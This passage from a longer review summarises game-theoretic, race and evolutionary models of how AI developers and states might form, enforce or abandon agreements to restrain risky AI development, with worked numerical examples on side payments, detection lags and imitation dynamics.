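Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, added an agreement. The countries in their model are identical, averse to risk and unable to pay one another. Each unit of effort costs the same, but its benefit may be high or low. They assumed risk aversion because climate change may harm much of a country's population at once. Economists often treat countries as risk-neutral, but they do so because a large population can pool many independent risks. An AI catastrophe could also harm much of a population at once.

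They found opposite effects in two cases that differ in where the risk comes from. In one, countries contribute to something useful, such as research. If nobody contributes, nobody gains or loses anything, so the risk comes from contributing, which may bring no benefit. Risk-averse members therefore contribute less in an agreement of any given size. But a large contribution then becomes worthwhile only with more members, so an additional country has more reason to join.

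In the other case, countries reduce something harmful, such as pollution. Outsiders keep polluting, so members face risk even if they do nothing, and cutting their own pollution reduces it. Members therefore cut more in an agreement of any given size. A smaller group is enough to make the effort worthwhile, so fewer countries join.

The identical developers in the previous section show how large the difference can be. Each developer lost 3.5 points by restraining itself, and each act of restraint gave every developer 1 point, so four joined. Suppose instead that each act is equally likely to be worth 0.6 or 1.4 points. If restraint is the gamble, it takes six members for each to gain in both cases, because 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. If restraint reduces an existing gamble, three members are enough for each to gain in the worse case, where an act is worth 1.4 points, because 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Boucher and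 Bramoullé's results imply that six join in the first situation and three in the second, provided that members can restrain themselves on a large enough scale and their risk aversion takes a standard form.

The number of members does not always show how much protection an agreement provides. In Boucher and Bramoullé's pollution simulation, rising uncertainty reduced membership from ten countries to nine. Effort per member fell at that point, then rose as uncertainty increased further. In their simulation of a useful good, high uncertainty produced two stable agreements, one with many members and high effort, the other with few members and low effort.

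Both cases occur in AI. Paying for safety research is risky because it may lead nowhere, while slowing the development of a dangerous system reduces risk. More aversion to risk might therefore enlarge an agreement on research and shrink an agreement on slower development. Better information could have the opposite effect. But the models do not show whether cautious developers join more readily than bold ones, because all the countries in them have the same attitude to risk.

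### The order of joining and the cost of leaving

In the models above, developers choose once whether to join. Grabisch and colleagues instead let membership change step by step, as a Markov process, in which the chance of each move depends only on who belongs at the time. It starts with no members. At each step, one country that would gain by joining or leaving does so, and countries with more to gain are more likely to move. The process stops when no country would gain by moving.

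Some of the countries are vulnerable to pollution and suffer more as total emissions rise, while the others are invulnerable and suffer nothing. An invulnerable country that joins must still cut its emissions for the sake of the other members, so it never gains by joining an existing agreement. Such a country resembles a developer that expects no benefit from anyone's restraint.

Grabisch and colleagues worked out an example with three vulnerable countries and one invulnerable country. If leaving costs nothing, the process always ends with an agreement between two of the vulnerable countries. Total emissions are then 14.4 units, compared with 15.7 without cooperation and 11.3 if all four cooperate.

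A penalty for leaving can keep all four countries in the agreement. The invulnerable country gets 3.076 points in the full agreement and would get 4.5 outside, so it stays if the penalty is at least 1.424 points. The others would stay with a smaller one. Even with the penalty, the full agreement forms with a probability of only 0.19, because it forms only if the invulnerable country joins first. The vulnerable countries then join one by one, while the penalty keeps the invulnerable country from leaving. If a vulnerable country joins first, a second one joins and the process stops, because a third would lose by joining.

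The invulnerable country has little reason to go first. The probability of 0.19 depends on a convention that gives every country a payoff of zero before the agreement starts. This makes founding the agreement appear to gain the invulnerable country 4.5 points that it would have anyway.

Grabisch and colleagues also proposed sharing the benefits according to how much each country added to the members' total when it joined. On average, each vulnerable country then gives up about 0.47 points. The invulnerable country ends up with 4.5, exactly what it gets alone, so it is compensated for joining but has no positive reason to join. The rule also rewards waiting. The country with the most productive economy gets 14.4 points if it joins last, but only 11.8 if it joins straight after the invulnerable one.

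A charge for leaving works better alongside a payment for joining. In the agreement between A, B and C, A had to pay B 1.5 points to stop it from leaving. If B faced a 1.5-point charge for leaving, A would need to pay only C. A would then get 3 points, B 2.5 and C 2. Nobody would be worse off than under the agreement between A and B, and A would have a reason to propose the larger one.

But the charge for leaving may also deter a developer from signing. Suppose B is considering an agreement with A and thinks its own cost may later rise from 3.5 points to 4.5. If B can leave freely, it has nothing to lose by signing. If the charge is more than half a point, B would stay after its cost rose and end up with −0.5. It would then sign only if it thought the chance of the rise was below one half.

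The penalty for leaving an agreement need not be financial. Grabisch and colleagues mention damage to a country's reputation, but that risk did not stop Canada from leaving the Kyoto Protocol or the United States from leaving the Paris Agreement, two withdrawals they also note.

### What AI developers could offer one another

Money is the simplest side payment, but a company that pays a rival to delay a product may break competition law. Governments have more freedom to pay one another or to subsidise firms that restrain themselves. Non-members can also pay. In the example, D, E and F gain a total of 2 points when C joins, so they could help pay C without restraining themselves. Grabisch and colleagues describe an earlier model of climate agreements in which countries can choose to be supporters of this kind.

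Computing power is easier to use as a conditional payment than most other goods. According to a paper that Scholefield and colleagues cite, it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A donor could therefore measure what it provides and withdraw it after a breach. But the recipient can also use it to race. If C used it to undo half the safety gained from its restraint, A would give up 2.5 points for protection worth 1.5. The donor would need to control what the recipient runs, or provide the computing power only for agreed purposes.

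The owner of a more advanced model can provide access to it at little cost, and that access may be worth a lot to a developer that has fallen behind. The owner can cut off access if it keeps the model on its own servers. If it hands over the model itself, it cannot take the model back, and the recipient may catch up and then leave the agreement. But a recipient that depends on a rival's servers may fear losing access for reasons unrelated to safety.

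Some proposed treaties would pool development instead. Scholefield and colleagues review plans for an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to build models using more than a certain amount of computing power. If only members shared in its results, even a state that saw little danger would have a reason to join. But the states furthest ahead would have the most to lose by joining, because they would give up their chance to win the race on their own.

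Market access can reward members or punish outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. Suppose an outsider loses 2.6 points if it is excluded from members' markets. A, B, C and D would then join without any payments. If the loss were 3.1 points, E and F would join too, and nobody would be excluded. The total would be 27 points, but E and F would each end up with half a point less than with no agreement, so their membership would hardly be voluntary.

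The threat works only if members have large markets and are willing to close them. Two founding members may control too little of the market to inflict a loss of 2.6 points. They would also harm their own customers by excluding a useful product. An outside state with a large domestic market might not care about losing access to theirs. Companies have less leverage than governments, though a firm that sells chips or cloud services could refuse to supply outsiders.

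Sharing safety research may reduce membership if outsiders also benefit, though it seems the least troublesome offer because the donor can still use what it shares. Sakamoto (2011), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements among Asymmetric Countries and Welfare*, found that transferring technology can make a stable climate agreement smaller and leave countries worse off overall.

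The same can happen among the six developers. Suppose shared research lowers everyone's cost of restraint from 3.5 points to 2.9. A now restrains itself even if nobody else does, so B leaves. No other agreement is stable, and the total falls from 9 points to 5.1. If A instead shared the research only with members, and withdrew it from any that left, B would have an extra reason to stay. This condition is hard to enforce once researchers have published their results, and withholding safety research from outsiders could make the outsiders' systems more dangerous.

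For all these offers, the payer needs to know how much the recipient already cares. C needs 2.5 points to join the agreement with A and B. If C persuaded A that it gained only half a point from each act of restraint, C could demand 3. Developers that expect payment for their restraint therefore have a reason to seem less worried than they are.

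## Race models: when rivals hold back and what one firm's restraint achieves

In the coalition models, a developer loses a fixed number of points by restraining itself, but in a race the loss depends on what rivals do, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind. Race models can show when rivals would hold back without signing an agreement, and how much one developer's restraint achieves if the others carry on.

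### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each set their speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. The faster a firm goes, the faster its capability grows. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. If a firm pauses above the threshold, its system stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

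A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. They can do so safely by pacing, which means moving along the threshold at speed *g*. Whether they pace depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, compares with two cutoffs. The hazard may rise with distance above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

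The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. The hazard reduces the value of future profits as a higher discount rate would, so joint racing pays more than joint pacing when the hazard is below this cutoff. In that case no promise to pace forever can last, because a firm that races from a tie gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does.

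The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies when the rival races regardless. From a tie, slowing down would not make the firm safer, since the rival would advance the frontier anyway. But a firm with a small lead can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up, avoiding the hazard in the meantime but giving up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If the hazard is higher than that, the leader gains by slowing down, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

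If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, with time in years, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the range between them with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a very steep discount rate of 3. At a constant rate, that hazard means a 59 percent chance of disaster within a year. For each unit of a firm's initial annual profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.

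Pacing is the firm's best reply to a rival that will pace as long as the firm does and race otherwise. If the rival always races, the firm cannot get 0.40, and its best reply is to race at once. A firm with a lead of 0.1 would get 0.345 by doing so, compared with 0.340 if it paced until the rival caught up, which would take 0.2 years. As in the coordination game, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria.

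Firms in this example pace only when the hazard is high, because capability is so profitable. Racing adds 0.5 to the annual growth rate of profits, so firms pace only if the hazard is at least 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of disaster in a year. If racing added only 0.1, the threshold would be a chance of about 10 percent. These firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also counted society's losses would pace at lower hazards.

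Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Whether firms pause also depends on how long safety would take to catch up. If both firms are already above the threshold and face a constant hazard of 0.9, they would pause only if catching up took no more than about six and a half weeks. With a longer wait, the lost growth and the danger they would still face make racing the better choice. When one firm is ahead, pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead by holding back while the follower races to draw level.

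Cooperation can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

### The threat that sustains pacing

Firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, the threat to race forever after a single breach. The threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a racing rival. But after a breach, both firms would be better off forgiving it than racing forever, as in the repeated game between two developers.

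Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with hazards in this range, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers pacing forever to racing forever at every level of capability, so the less willing firm determines whether pacing can last. Suppose firm A has the profits in the example, but firm B's profit responds more strongly to its own capability, with an *α* of 3. At a constant hazard of 0.9, A gets 0.40 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, while B gets 0.50 by pacing and 0.526 by racing. B races because it gets more that way, and A then races too.

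A side payment from A to B might help for a while. If both firms start with the same profit, A gains 0.055 from pacing and B loses 0.026, so A could compensate B and still gain. But B's profit grows faster, and after about a year and a half B's loss from further pacing would exceed A's gain.

The firms in this proof differ only in how they earn profits. They agree on the hazard and discount the future at the same rate, so the model leaves out differences in risk preferences. Its lower cutoff still shows what would happen if their beliefs about the hazard differed. Each firm can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and it judges that payoff by its own estimate of the hazard. If A believes the hazard is 0.9 and B believes it is 0.4, B expects to gain by racing, so pacing cannot last however worried A is.

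### How quickly firms must notice a breach

AI firms use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not immediately notice that a firm has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before new capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk. During the lag, one firm can race while its rival still holds back. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the first firm has a lead that it can keep.

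In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible if firms detect breaches within 0.61 years, or about seven months. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about a month. At 1 or above, pacing is possible with any detection lag, and below 0.5 it is impossible even with a very short one. Monitoring therefore matters most at intermediate hazards, where firms that see less danger need to detect breaches sooner. Joint racing remains an equilibrium with any lag, so transparency can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

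Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal progress. This would help both firms, because each could then rely on the other to pace itself.

A simpler model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* shows how detection interacts with risk preferences. Two powers have an agreement worth 1 to each. If one defects, a race follows. Let *U* be the value of winning it, *p* the probability that it ends in catastrophe, and *w* the first defector's chance of winning otherwise. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side defects if

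*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1

When the value of victory (*U*) is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe (*p*) is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Slow detection raises that chance. If the other power values victory at 2 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, it would defect if its chance of winning exceeded 53 percent. Inspections slow enough to give the first defector a 60 percent chance would therefore keep the more cautious power in the agreement but not the other.

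The same condition can describe the decision to join. A front-runner with an 80 percent chance of winning and a *U* of 1.5 would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six. If it put the risk above one in three, it would join even if it were certain to win any race that did not end in catastrophe. (The paper gives this last limit as 1/*U*, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*.)

Stricter enforcement can also backfire. Inspections reveal a breach quickly, so the other side can respond. Chips that block forbidden work make a breach harder, but a power that bypassed them could gain a large lead while its rival's chips still blocked that work.

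### What makes three labs hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a numerical model of a race among three identical labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research, and a larger share lets it finish sooner. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps its existing business and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that business. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

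Delay gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the total hazard. The question for a lab is how large that reduction must be before it will accept another month. The paper calls this amount the hurdle and measures it by what a month's delay at all the labs would achieve:

hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. In the baseline there are three labs, *r* is 0.25 percent, *κ* is 7.5 percent and *π* is one half.

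A lab that delays by a month loses 0.25 percent of its payoff to discounting and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. Its delay alone achieves only a third of what a delay at all three labs would, so the joint reduction must be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. The total has three parts:

- discounting, at 0.25 percent;
- the hazard externality, at 0.5 percent, which arises because a lab ignores the benefit of its delay to its rivals;
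- the contest for the prize, at 7.5 percent.

A common rule makes every lab arrive at the same time, so no lab's odds change and the labs take the full benefit into account. Discounting is the only remaining factor, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent.

In the baseline, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into this research, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent probability. Such a rule would be close to a pause, and labs might accept a milder one more readily. A rule that adds at most 12 months can, at best, lower the probability to 47 percent.

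The 75 percent is an input that the paper took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. It did not measure how strongly the contest drives real labs. The contest's 7.5 percent is the remainder that discounting and the externality could not explain.

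A second calibration starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. Racing labs then require a reduction of 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the common rule's 0.25 percent. The common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. The contest matters less than in the baseline. Removing it would close 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule instead of 91 percent, or 20 percent instead of 39 percent if the externality had already been removed.

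If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to explain why labs move this fast, even without a contest between them. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If those are right, reducing the prize for being first might do little to slow the labs down.

All three labs in this model have the same beliefs and stakes, so it too leaves out differing risk preferences. The hurdle still suggests how a sceptical lab would behave. At the baseline racing speed, a lab that puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent values a month's joint delay at about 1.7 percent. In the baseline contest, it would need 8.3 percent to accept that delay, so it would want to go even faster.

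### What one lab's restraint achieves

The same model can show what happens if one lab slows down and its rivals choose their best replies. The second-to-last column gives the probability of catastrophe if one lab adopts the research share, and the last column gives it if all three do.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | One lab restrains | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
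| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A lab that almost stops research lowers the probability from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this drop comes from the lab's own restraint, since the probability would still have fallen to 61 percent if its rivals had not slowed down at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports these results only for the 75 percent scenario.

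The model's payoffs explain why a lab would hesitate to slow down. A lab's existing business is worth 1 point, and when all three labs race, each expects about 0.5. A lab that slows to 0.06 percent alone gets 0.4, because its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent, while each rival's payoff doubles to 1.0. Under the common rule, each lab gets 1.6. But a lab that returned to 50 percent while the others complied would get 2.2, so the full agreement is not internally stable in the sense used in the coalition models.

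Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize. When one lab falls back, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But as long as its chance of winning is below 50%, a month's lead also raises that chance by more than before, which encourages it to speed up. For small changes, rivals slow down if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of a lab's existing business.

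With two labs, when one holds back, the other always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times, so a small act of restraint gets no response. With six labs, the threshold rises to 24 times. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up in a crowded industry.

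Each lab's hurdle also rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four would put in the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent probability. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows.

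Labs could also remove the incentive to race by publishing all their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they slow to the common rule's pace even though no rule limits their speed. In practice, labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would read the findings. An agreement to publish would also invite free-riding, since a lab that kept its findings secret while reading everyone else's would be the only one with a head start.

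*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common speed would not hold, but Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual pacing can hold without outside enforcement. The results differ mainly because the first paper's three labs each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can respond when another speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at once or after a lag. If the three labs could retaliate quickly, a deserter would soon be back in a race worth 0.5 points instead of 1.6, and the pledge might survive. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast labs can detect a breach and react.

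### Why the White House Accord does not slow the race in the model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the White House Accord, whose signatories promise safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, each lab still chooses its research share, gains as much as before by arriving early, and faces the same hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, so the labs keep racing. Making the promises legally binding would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

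The Accord could still lower risk by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using all their remaining computing power, and this would offset part of the safety gain. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

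Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and labs kept their old speed, the probability would fall to 63 percent. Because labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements the paper tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

The model does not cover how well the audits work or what rivals learn from them. If audits revealed each company's internal progress to the others, they could shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain. But the Accord does not require companies to publish the results, so the audits may not shorten it.

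### When fear restrains a race and when it speeds one up

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Teams in that model can give up safety for speed. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the danger in the model grows when winning brings a larger advantage, when more teams compete and when teams know too much about one another's progress. The teams differ in capability but fear disaster equally, and the harm from disaster cannot exceed the value of winning.

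In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also study developers that make a single choice between speed and safety. They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. This result concerns the number of developers rather than their attitudes to risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows the loss from catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A winner that raced, unlike one that paused, has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, with the same loss to both states. The outcome depends on the size of that loss and on the gap between the states. The ranges below give the loss as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and follow from the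 paper's formulas when the loser of a safe race gets nothing. A state described as far ahead would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice.

| Outcome | States level | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.0 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Front-runner pauses, laggard races | – | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.7 |

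When the two states are evenly matched, trust matters under a wide range of conditions, because each would pause if it expected the other to. When one is far ahead, the laggard is the obstacle to a mutual pause. The front-runner gains little by cutting corners because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard's best chance of winning is to keep racing after its rival has paused.

A pause is easier when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. If the loser got 30 percent of the winner's payoff instead of nothing, two evenly matched states could both pause once the cost exceeded 0.8, instead of 1.6.

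The model's assumptions about pausing are generous, however, because a state that pauses can still win, and its win is perfectly safe. "Pausing" here is therefore closer to careful development than to a moratorium.

The paper assumes that both states consider a catastrophe equally harmful, and it leaves differing beliefs to future work. But each state's choice depends only on its own estimate of the harm. Suppose two equally capable states rate the harm at 10 and 1. The state with the higher estimate pauses whatever its rival does, and the other races. A difference in their estimates therefore has the same effect as a difference in capability.

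Greater fear makes restraint more likely in all these cases, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater fear may have no effect. In Tan's model, two players are about to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and the first player wins *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*.

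- Deploying first is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*.

The shared loss appears in both lines and cancels out, so a player deploys whenever *qV* exceeds *I*. With *q* at 0.8, *I* at 10 and *D* at 100, the player deploys if the prize is worth more than 12.5 points. But the player expects to do better than if nobody deployed only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 262.5, but players still deploy at 12.5. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited disaster would not stop the race.

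This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that when a player waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that paces can help keep the frontier safe as long as its rival paces too, so the loss does not cancel out when the firm compares its options. Tan's result applies to the last move of a race in which the rival is sure to deploy. It is weaker evidence for Tan's further claim that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because a successful pause would stop both players from deploying.

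Tan also leaves unequal losses to future research. Given the subtraction, they would seem to make no difference, since each player's own loss appears on both sides of its comparison. Unequal confidence does matter. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. It then believes that deploying first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 100, that is worth 10 points, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small.

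In these race models, a player that thinks its rivals are less careful than itself deploys sooner the more it fears catastrophe. A developer's stated fear is therefore poor evidence that it will join or keep an agreement, unless it also trusts its rivals to be about as careful as itself.

Sharing the prize would remove the pressure to deploy early. In Tan's example, if the second player to deploy received 40 percent of the prize, neither would deploy until the prize was worth 62.5 points, which is the best threshold for the two of them together.

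These models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know more about each other. Such knowledge is dangerous in the 2016 model, but pacing depends on it in Fudenberg and Koh's. Tan's account suggests that both could be right because the effect of monitoring can change during the race. Early on, reliable monitoring can assure a developer that its rival is nowhere near deployment, so it has time to be careful. Near the end, the same monitoring may show a trailing developer that it is about to lose and push it to deploy an unsafe system.

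### Few players, a known hazard and equal losses

Most of these models have two players. In a model like Fudenberg and Koh's, where the danger depends on the most advanced system, each additional firm at the frontier must also prefer pacing. If each firm independently has an 80 percent chance of being willing, the chance that all are willing is 64 percent with two firms but only 26 percent with six. Firms well behind the frontier matter less because they can race without adding to the danger until they catch up, so an agreement could leave them out at first.

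A partial agreement reduces risk more when each lab creates its own hazard. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one of three labs can lower the risk by holding back, even if the other two keep racing. If the danger depended only on the leader, the same restraint would help only if it slowed the leader. The models do not establish which assumption is more accurate.

They also assume that everyone knows the hazard. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that knows the hazard is 0.55 gets 0.392 by racing and 0.40 by pacing, so it is willing to pace. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0.05 or 1.05, the average is the same, but racing is worth 0.408, because the profits from a long race when the danger is low outweigh the losses from a short one when it is high. Uncertainty can therefore make a firm unwilling to pace if it cares only about expected profit,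 though a firm that dislikes gambles might still prefer to pace.

The three-lab model's least realistic assumption is that every lab would lose the same amount in a catastrophe. A lab with a large existing business to lose has more reason to wait than one with nothing at stake besides the prize. If one lab had no other business, its hurdle at the start of a level race would be about 16 percent a month instead of 8.3. If its business were worth ten times the baseline amount, the hurdle would be about 2 percent. On this reasoning, an established company with large profits to protect should be easier to recruit than a start-up with little to lose, even if both believe the same forecasts.

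## How safety commitments spread or die out by imitation: evolutionary models

Developers in the race models work out their best strategy, while those in evolutionary models tend to copy whoever is doing better. Restraint spreads if developers that practise it earn more than those that don't. If they earn less, it dies out, even when universal restraint would be best for everyone.

### How developers copy one another

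In most of these models, one developer drawn at random compares its payoff with that of another. If the other earns *d* points more, the first copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*))

where *β* is the intensity of selection. If *β* is 0, payoffs don't matter and the developer in effect tosses a coin. If *β* is 0.1, it copies a rival that earns 10 points more with a probability of 73 percent, and one that earns 10 points less with a probability of 27 percent. If *β* is 1, a gap of 10 points makes the choice almost certain.

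Occasionally a developer tries a new strategy at random. If this happens rarely enough, either every developer has copied the new strategy, which modellers call fixation, or it has disappeared by the time another is tried. In a population of 100, a new strategy that does exactly as well as the existing one reaches fixation one time in 100. Modellers use the fixation probabilities for every pair of strategies to calculate the stationary distribution, the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

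### A race in which unsafe development spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this rule to an AI race. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 compete over *W* rounds for a prize *B*. In every round they also share a smaller benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. Safe development costs *c* per round and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves at speed *s*. A developer's payoff in a single round is therefore:

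| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything it has earned with probability *p*, the disaster risk. The hazard is private, because its rival loses nothing. (The paper also allows for unsafe developers being found out, which the calculations here leave aside.)

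The paper's usual values are *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100 for a short race. The prize is then worth 100 points per round, so the smaller benefits hardly matter. If the disaster risk is 60 percent, a developer's average payoff per round over the whole race is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 61 | 30.8 |

An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in two thirds of its rival's time and takes the whole prize. This earns it 152 points per round, of which it keeps 40 percent on average. The payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma. If *β* is 0.1 and one developer among 100 safe ones turns unsafe, there is a 65 percent chance that all the others end up copying it. If all of them do, the average payoff falls from 51 to 30.8, and a lone developer that returns to safety has practically no chance of being copied by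 all the others.

Han and colleagues found two thresholds for disaster risk in short races. Above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent here, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But safety spreads more readily than unsafety only above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Risks between the two thresholds form a dilemma zone, where imitation leads developers away from what is jointly best. If five developers compete in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

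Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Against an unsafe rival, a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls half a step behind in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so it never catches up and loses the prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same problem when they detect a breach too late. In a race of a million rounds, the prize matters less than the benefits along the way, and retaliation works. Without monitoring, developers that retaliate displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25 percent, although developers would jointly earn more from unsafe development until the risk reaches 50 percent.

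A related model adds developers that start unsafe and then copy their rival. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, the most common strategy in that model varies with the maximum risk: always being unsafe at 10 percent, starting unsafe and then copying at 60 percent, and starting safe and then copying at 90 percent.

The 33 percent threshold depends on Han and colleagues' questionable choice to measure payoffs per round. A developer that finishes in two thirds of the time then gets 50 percent more per round from the same prize. This makes sense if it can start another race immediately. If there is only one race, two safe developers get 5,100 points each, while two unsafe ones get 5,133 before accounting for the risk of disaster. Safety is then better for both once that risk exceeds 0.65 percent. Almost all of what the paper calls the innovation zone, where unsafe development is supposedly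 better for everyone, would belong to the dilemma zone. Neither calculation includes harm to the public.

Han and colleagues also let a disaster wipe out the safe rival's payoff, and in short races this made little difference. But a safe developer that has lost the race has only 0.6 points per round left to lose, so this result is weak evidence about a catastrophe that would also destroy a company's existing business.

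### Commitments that bind only those who make them

Developers could try to stop unsafe rivals by punishing them. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer can slow down a rival that acted unsafely in the previous round, but doing so also slows the safe developer. The safe developer might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate.

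If punishment reduces the unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. In a population of unsafe developers facing a disaster risk of 10 percent, the punisher earns about 71 points per round and the unsafe developers earn 69, so they start copying it. Once everyone has copied it, each earns only 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because punishment has suppressed unsafe development that, by the model's measure, did more good than harm. They found that rewards, which speed up safe developers, avoid this problem.

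Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, therefore restricted punishment to developers that had promised to be safe. Before each race, both developers can commit themselves, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct | Punishes a cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
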